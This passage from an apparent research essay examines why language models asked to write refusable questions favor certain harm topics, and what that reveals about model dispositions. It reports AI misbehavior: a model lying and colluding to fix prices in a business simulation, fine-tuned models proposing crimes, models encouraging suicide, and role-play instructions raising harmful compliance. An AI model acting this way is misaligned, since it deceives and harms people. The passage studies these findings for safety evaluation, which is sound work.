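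The model effect $\mu_m$ and the prompt effect $\pi_p$ raise or lower all topics together, so they can't explain why models pick one topic over another. If wording changes which topics models pick, $\beta$, $\theta$ and $\gamma$ will differ between wordings, so the researchers should estimate them separately for each wording. The term $u_k$ is the remaining effect of a topic that is shared across all models and wordings. Without it, the regression would treat 300 topics, 40 wordings and two models as 24,000 independent observations, although there are only 300 topics to compare.

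If a topic never appears, its count is zero, and zero has no logarithm. In practice one would fit the same equation to the raw counts of titles with a multinomial model, which accepts zeros, and add 1 to each count of safety prompts before taking the logarithm.

### An invented example

The counts for the four topics below are made up. Art forgery is rare in the world but people like to write about it, and shoplifting is the reverse.

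| | Documents in pretraining text | Refused prompts in safety data | Cases in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 10,000 | 50 | 700,000 |
| Phishing | 20,000 | 350 | 280,000 |
| Bomb-making | 30,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Art forgery | 40,000 | 50 | 19,000 |

Each explanation predicts a different set of shares from these counts. In both versions of the post-training explanation, the model starts from the proportions in the text. Safety training then multiplies them by the number of refused prompts for each topic in one version, and divides them by that number in the other.

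| | Text ($\beta=1$) | Text, exaggerated ($\beta=2$) | World ($\gamma=1$) | Safety data reproduced ($\beta=1,\ \theta=1$) | Safety data suppress ($\beta=1,\ \theta=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 10% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 18% |
| Phishing | 20% | 13% | 28% | 27% | 5% |
| Bomb-making | 30% | 30% | 0.1% | 63% | 5% |
| Art forgery | 40% | 53% | 1.9% | 8% | 72% |

Art forgery comes first in three of the five columns, so the leading topic alone would leave three possible explanations. The ratio of art forgery to bomb-making separates them better, because it is 1.3 if the model follows text, 1.8 if it exaggerates text, and about 15 if safety training suppresses the topics it covers. There is no column for internal evaluation because no count predicts what a model would favor.

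Four topics can illustrate the predictions but can't test them. An intercept and three coefficients will fit any four numbers exactly, including nonsense.

### Changing one cause at a time

Even a clean regression shows only correlation. If developers write many refusals about a topic because they consider it the classic forbidden subject, and web authors see it the same way, counting examples can't fully separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the web text. An experiment that changes one cause and holds the others constant would give much stronger evidence.

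The easiest test is to collect titles from Olmo 3's base model and from each later stage, then compare their topic shares. The line that skips supervised fine-tuning is especially useful because its reinforcement learning covers math, code, instruction following and a general mix. If its topic shares shift the same way as the conversational model's, safety examples in supervised fine-tuning probably aren't the cause.

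The checkpoints being compared have to come from the same line of training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, collected a base, a fine-tuned and a further-trained checkpoint for each of seven models. For one of them, InternLM2, the developer had published two pretrained models, and only one was the parent of the fine-tuned version. Comparing the fine-tuned version with the other would have mixed the effect of extra pretraining with that of fine-tuning.

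The best checkpoints to compare are those on either side of a boundary between training stages, where the Olmo team switched to different material. Checkpoints from within a stage are less informative if the developer shuffles the text, because the mix of topics then hardly changes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from Olmo 3's first stage alone. Merullo and colleagues have a program that counts terms in the batches a model has trained on up to any point, and it searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in a day on 900 processors.

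**Retraining small models.** Olmicro makes this affordable. It is a set of five small base models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* puts the pretraining time of the smallest at about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Researchers could train it on four versions of its text:

- the original text;
- the original plus enough ordinary articles about art forgery to quadruple the count;
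- the original plus the same number of documents that mention art forgery as something assistants refuse to help with;
- the original plus the same number of articles claiming that art forgery is one of the most common crimes.

Each version would replace an equal amount of unrelated text, so the total stays the same. Three runs of each version would measure how much results vary by chance, and the whole experiment would take about 12 days on one machine. Every model would go through the same short post-training.

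If raw frequency drives the choice, quadrupling the articles raises a topic's share from 2% to about 7.5% with a $\beta$ of 1, or to about 25% with a $\beta$ of 2. If conditional frequency matters more, the documents about refusal will have a much larger effect than the ordinary articles. If the model's picture of the world matters, the false crime claims should have the largest effect, although a model this small may not make the inference.

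Some earlier work suggests that changes to pretraining can survive post-training. Islam and Zaman cite Minder and colleagues, who changed pretraining, kept post-training identical and still found effects, though their method also needed a further step to tie the behavior to the assistant's persona. Ai2 suggests testing a different recipe by branching from a saved checkpoint, which would save most of the cost.

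**Altering the safety data.** Changing many topics at once would be a better test than changing one. Researchers could randomly assign each of 120 topics to have 10, 40 or 160 refused prompts, then fine-tune the Olmo 3 base model on the resulting 8,400 prompts, somewhat fewer than the number of examples CoCoNot supplies to the existing recipe. Because the assignment is random, the number of prompts has no systematic connection with how topics appear in text or the world. If models pick topics in proportion to their safety data, the rate at which they pick topics with 160 prompts should rise 16-fold relative to topics with 10. With a $\theta$ of 0.5 it should rise fourfold, and under suppression it should fall. If topics within each group vary by about one natural-log unit, 40 topics per group are enough to detect a difference of about 1.6-fold between groups.

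The remaining intervention edits the internal features that represent how favorable a topic is, without changing the model's training, as in the experiments on preference directions. This is easier with titles than with full questions because the researcher only has to check whether one short phrase replaces another.

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause at work.

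| Explanation | Regression | Base and tuned models | More text on one topic | More safety prompts on one topic | Edited evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining frequency | $\beta$ near 1 | Same pattern in both | Share rises | No change | No change |
| Real-world frequency | $\gamma$ above 0, even with accurate text counts | Same pattern in both | Share rises only if the text makes the harm seem common | No change | No change |
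| Safety data reproduced | $\theta$ above 0 | Pattern appears with safety training | Little change after tuning | Share rises | No change |
| Safety data suppress | $\theta$ below 0 | Well-covered topics fade with safety training | Share rises | Share falls | No change |
| Mode collapse | $\beta$ grows above 1 with tuning | Same leaders, with a bigger lead after tuning | Rise is larger after tuning | No change specific to the topic | No change |
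| Internal evaluation | $u_k$ follows a separate measure of evaluation | Pattern changes when the evaluation does | No change unless the evaluation changes | No change unless the evaluation changes | Share follows the edit |

The mode collapse row is based on the assumption that tuning exaggerates the base model's preferences. Ansari's results on random numbers didn't fit that assumption, so if a different topic became the most common after tuning, that wouldn't rule out mode collapse. It would just make the experiment with the safety data more important.

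### How the experiment could mislead

Errors in the counts are the most likely source of a wrong answer, because noisy text counts can make the real world appear to matter when only text does. Counting the text twice by unrelated methods, such as phrase searches and labeled random samples, would correct for this. Two lists of phrases wouldn't work because they would share many of their mistakes. If the error has half the variance of the true values, the two counts will have a correlation of about 0.67, which can be used to estimate roughly what error-free counts would have shown.

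It also isn't obvious how to count duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile were duplicates, as were about half the documents in another large corpus. A model trains on every copy, but a thousand copies of one page about bombs may teach it a single stock example rather than a broad subject. Researchers should run the analysis twice, once counting every copy and once counting each distinct document only once.

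The list of topics may also be incomplete. Titles that fit no topic belong in a leftover category, and if it holds more than a few percent of titles, the list needs more topics. Topic size matters too, because exaggeration reduces a subject's share when the list splits that subject into many topics. Repeating the regression with 150 and 600 topics would show whether the coefficients depend on how the topics are divided.

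The causes may also interact. Refusal examples might have little effect on a subject that the model barely knows, in which case a single $\theta$ would average over topics where safety data matter and topics where they don't. Adding the product of $\log T$ and $\log n$ to the regression would test for this. Text also influences which safety prompts developers choose, so once the regression includes safety data, $\beta$ measures only the part of text's effect that doesn't pass through those choices.

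Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. For factual relations, Merullo and colleagues found a threshold of about 1,000 joint appearances in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the threshold was about 4,000 in a 1-billion-parameter model. A smaller model might miss rare harms that a larger one would name. The Olmicro models share one recipe across five sizes, so they at least allow a check for a trend. A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's benchmark score to within 0.3 points. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, claims even better predictions for much larger models. But those are predictions of overall performance, and topic shares could change abruptly with size even while performance improves smoothly.

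If the three frequencies explain 70% of the variation between topics, the other 30% will include counting errors, sampling noise, text that nobody thought to count, and accidents such as a topic having a short and familiar name, as well as any effect of the model's own reasoning or preference. A topic's leftover $u_k$ could be the same in every model because all of them were trained on the same famous article. To credit any of the remainder to the model's evaluation of the topics, researchers would need to measure that evaluation separately, for example from the model's choices between pairs of harmless tasks on the same subjects, and use it to predict the leftovers before looking at them. They would then have to change the evaluation and show that the titles change with it.

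## What can chosen topics show about a model's dispositions?

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. For a language model, let $P(a\mid x)$ be the chance that it does $a$ in circumstances $x$. Its disposition to do $a$ is the pattern of these chances over all the circumstances it might meet. A single number loses some of that pattern, but the natural one is a weighted average,

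$$D(a)=\sum_x w(x)\,P(a\mid x)$$

where $w(x)$ is how often each set of circumstances comes up.

An ability requires much less than a disposition. A model can do $a$ if $P(a\mid x)$ is high for some $x$, however unusual. All 23 models in *HarmProfile* wrote harmful material in every category when the task required it, so they all had the ability, whatever they would do otherwise. Knowledge of a topic requires less still, since a model can have information about how phishing works and use it only to warn people. Guo and colleagues measured something different from both, namely what models would write under a single $x$, one long and unusual instruction.

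Testing a model under only one set of circumstances can be very misleading. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, put harmful questions to three open models. Given only the question, the models produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With instructions before the conversation to play a character likely to comply, the rate was 65.3% to 88.5%. Suppose a model has rates of 1% and 80%, and one harmful question in a thousand comes with such instructions. Its average rate is then 1.08%, close to the 1% without them. But how much weight to give each rate depends on the purpose. An attacker can use the instructions every time, so someone worried about deliberate misuse should care about the 80%.

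Researchers who measure tendencies directly use many tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) labels each task with the range of a trait that suits it, because too much of a trait such as caution can be as bad as too little. It then estimates the trait from a model's responses across tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar abilities differed predictably in performance when they differed in traits such as risk aversion.

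### Writing about a harm when asked

A reply reveals more about a tendency when models with the tendency are much more likely to give it than models without it. Guo and colleagues' request worked on almost all the leading models they tested. If a model with a tendency to help fraudsters would comply 95% of the time and a model without it 90% of the time, seeing a model comply multiplies the odds that it has the tendency by only 1.06.

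Training experiments suggest the same thing about requested content. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, but the same code no longer has this effect if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss this technique, called inoculation prompting, in *The Persona Selection Model*. Their explanation is that supplying bad code on request fits a helpful character, while slipping it in unasked suggests a malicious one.

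Compliance shows that a model's refusals are weak, which matters for misuse, but it is much poorer evidence that the model would cause the harm itself. How a model acts while pursuing some other goal is better evidence of that. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. In pursuit of that goal, it lied in negotiations and colluded with other sellers to fix prices, which is a crime.

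The topic was the only part of the output that the models in *Involuntary Jailbreak* chose themselves, and what it shows about their dispositions depends on why they chose it.

### What would follow from each explanation

If a model chooses harm topics according to how often they appear in its training text, the share of each topic in its answers is evidence about that text. An outsider could use these shares as a rough guide to training data that the developer hasn't disclosed. The shares would not help distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one trained on the same text.

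If the harm topics a model picks matched how often those harms occur in the real world, that would mainly matter to people who let models write test questions. The questions would cover common harms well and rare ones badly, which might suit a bank's fraud team but not someone testing whether a model will help with biological weapons. The match wouldn't show that the model is inclined to commit the common harms.

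The post-training explanation is harder to interpret because its two versions have opposite implications for safety. If models reproduce the topics in their refusal training, the most common topic is one that developers trained against heavily, and an ordinary request about it may well be firmly refused. If refusal training suppresses topics, the missing topics have the strongest safeguards. A tall bar for fraud could therefore mean that fraud is well guarded or that it was neglected. The developer could find out by counting the examples of each topic in its safety data, but an outsider with only the chart couldn't.

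The topic shares would be direct evidence of how the model weighs one harm against another only if its choices came from an internal evaluation of the topics. Even then, a high rating for fraud would be worrying if the model represented fraud as a good thing to bring about, but not if it merely rated fraud as a good example of something to refuse.

### Characters and role-play

Some researchers doubt that a language model has aims of its own that its outputs could reveal. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it is better to think of a chatbot as playing a character. They build on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On this view the model is a simulator that can produce endless characters, and many of them remain possible until the text rules them out.

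Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and may name a different object if the user regenerates its final reply. Likewise, a reply about money laundering needn't come from a standing interest in it. Shanahan and colleagues accept that abusive or threatening output shows something about the model, namely that its training text included people and characters who behave that way. They deny that it exposes a hidden agenda, because they think there is no "true authentic voice" underneath.

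The role-play argument is a good reason not to read a topic chart as evidence of what a model secretly wants, but dispositions are still worth looking for. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm, such as fraud, even if it is only playing a role. A model that reliably plays the same character in many circumstances has a disposition in the sense that matters for safety. Their argument also concerns base models, and they say that the effect of fine-tuning on it is unclear. *From Simulation to Enaction* presents evidence that a tuned model may settle on an answer before writing it, which fits poorly with the twenty-questions picture.

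Marks and colleagues give post-training a larger role. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. They work out what a reply implies by asking what sort of character would give it.

If asked for something a chatbot should refuse, a kind character and a malicious one would both probably mention fraud or a bomb, because those are the obvious examples, so the choice hardly helps to tell them apart. An odd choice could be more informative. A model that kept coming back to harming its own developer would be more worrying than one that kept listing phishing, even though phishing is far more common in practice.

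Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The underlying model might have its own goals and only play the Assistant, or it might have none and work like a neutral simulation. They also describe a case in between. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, although no single character has that aim. This tendency would be a disposition of the whole system, and it wouldn't show up in a list of harm topics.

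Lu and colleagues studied how firmly models stay in the Assistant's character. They recorded the activations of three open models acting as ordinary assistants and playing up to 275 other roles. The difference between the two averages gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Their position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message.

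The drift correlates with harmful behavior. In a test on Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues had the model answer one question in a role and then gave it a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end but the demon gave more harmful answers.

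Guo and colleagues' instruction is unlike anything in an ordinary conversation, so it may have moved their models along this axis, away from the assistant end. Researchers could check this with an open model such as DeepSeek R1. If its activations were far from the assistant end while it wrote refused questions, its topics would be evidence about a character that the instruction evoked, perhaps not the one users normally meet.

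The best case for treating spontaneous output as a sign of stable preferences is an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. It had preferred one in earlier tests and rated the other, a harmful task, among the worst. The text stopped just before the result. In one version, the model gave 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. It favored the side that led to the preferred task across 50 versions, half with heads and tails swapped, while its base model mostly gave each side about 50%.

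In the coin-flip test, nobody asked the model for a preference, and it was completing a user's sentence rather than writing as the Assistant. More importantly, a separate set of tests had measured the preferences, and the coin flips confirmed them in quite different circumstances. The topic charts have no such second measurement. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model itself has these preferences or the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, but either would count as a disposition.

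The experiment compares tasks the model likes with tasks it dislikes, so it doesn't show whether the model prefers one harm over another. It would be easy to adapt to test this. One result of the coin flip could lead to a request for the title of a question about fraud, and the other to a request for one about self-harm. Since the prompt names both subjects, a topic's familiarity should matter less than it does in a free choice.

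### When volunteered content did reveal a change

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case where the content a model volunteered did reflect a broad change in the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code containing security holes. Afterwards it gave malicious replies to prompts unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests and three answers to each: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and gave every copy the same 44 test prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious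 intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers, whether obvious or subtle, became broadly misaligned.

In one test prompt, a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. A copy of the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The fact that it proposed crimes in reply to a harmless question is more revealing than which crimes it chose. The last two are non-violent, so a chart of its harm topics might have looked normal.

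Wang and colleagues set up their comparison in a way that makes it sound to infer a change in the model from these replies. The copies trained on correct answers had the same kind of extra training on the same requests, so extra training alone can't be the cause. The prompts ranged from hangovers and politics to what the model would do as ruler of the world, so a quirk of one wording is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also made the change themselves, so they knew what differed between the copies. Guo and colleagues had no control model, used one instruction and didn't change the models they tested. They aimed to show that the instruction works, which didn't require a control model, varied prompts or changes to the models.

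Wang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, and searched 2.1 million of these for ones that became more active after the bad training. In ordinary text, the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies' activations suppressed such replies.

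The content of unsafe replies can also reflect a model's training, at least when every model gets the same prompts and the same grader. Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. But the new training doesn't wholly explain the pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied between test questions, and that the models' activations on those questions before the narrow training could predict the misalignment scores after it.

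This case supports only limited conclusions. Betley and colleagues chose the 44 prompts because they might bring out bad behavior, so the results don't show how often misaligned replies occur in everyday use. Just 35 short training steps on secure code also brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0.1%, so a disposition can evidently be stable across conversations but easy to remove with further training. Wang and colleagues add that their job was fairly easy because they already knew which behavior to look for and it was common enough to find without much sampling.

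The case also shows that a model could have a disposition toward fraud even if it picks fraud only because of statistics in its training text, since every tendency a trained model has comes from its training somehow. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of features like the toxic persona in four open models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned replies in normal models to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. The features seem to have come from ordinary web text, yet they affected behavior across unrelated subjects.

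If topic choice follows word counts, a model would have the same topic shares with or without a harmful disposition. The shares therefore wouldn't show whether the model has one. Finding out would require testing how the model behaves when the request changes.

### What a measure of disposition has to show

Psychologists measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They therefore ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores are good evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models by this standard. When the papers presenting the tests defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and "harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical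 tests to compare results, and about half gave evidence that their test was valid.

To infer a disposition from topic shares, we first have to define the disposition. "A tendency toward fraud" could mean proposing fraud to people who ask for honest advice, committing it to reach a goal, or helping users who ask for help with it. A model might readily help users commit fraud but never propose it or commit it itself.

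A measure of a disposition should also agree with other measures of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic criteria: tests of the same trait should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). If the share of fraud in a model's refused questions measures a tendency toward fraud, models with a high share should also suggest more scams to users who need money and cheat more in simulated businesses. The share shouldn't correlate just as well with how much the model knows about fraud or how well it follows complicated instructions. Nobody appears to have checked whether the share meets either criterion.

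A check would need a lot of models. In the simplest statistical model, each measure is the sum of the trait and some independent noise, and the correlation between two measures is the product of their correlations with the trait:

$$r_{12}=\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If topic share has a correlation of 0.3 with the real disposition, and the better test, based on simulated businesses, has one of 0.8, then the two measures would have a correlation of 0.24 with each other. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% level would require about 134 models. With the 23 models in *HarmProfile*, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the same chance of detection. Models from one family aren't independent either, so the number of models needed is higher. It would probably be quicker to train models to have a known tendency, as in the work on emergent misalignment, and see whether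 their topic shares change.

### Consequences for safety testing

An empty category isn't evidence of safety, because the models that skipped self-harm, elections or sex crimes wrote about them once the request named them. Even in a better test, a low score can hide a change. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%.

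Self-harm shows how inferring a model's dispositions from the topics it chooses could go wrong. GPT-4.1 hardly ever chose self-harm when asked for questions to refuse. But in one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its usual character and encouraged suicidal thoughts. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained without refusals, for internal use, recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it. These results come from other models, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 has the same fault, but they do show that the danger on this topic lies largely in conversations where nobody requests anything harmful. Asking a model for forbidden questions can't detect that danger.

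Testers who let a model generate its own questions will also cover the risks unevenly. At GPT-4.1's estimated rate of one self-harm question in 670, collecting 100 would require generating about 67,000 questions, most on subjects already well covered. It makes more sense to fix the number of questions per topic in advance and use free generation only to look for missing topics. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws a set number from each group, for much the same reason.

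Comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, are meaningful only if they use the same prompt, classifier and list of topics. Even then, shares can mislead because they have to add up to 100%. For example, if 1,000 questions to an old version produce 600 unsafe outputs on fraud and 10 on self-harm, and the same questions to a new version produce 60 and 10, self-harm rises from 1.6% of unsafe outputs to 14% only because fraud has fallen. A reader who saw only the shares might think the new version was worse on self-harm. Reporting the number of unsafe outputs per question asked, for each topic, avoids this mistake.
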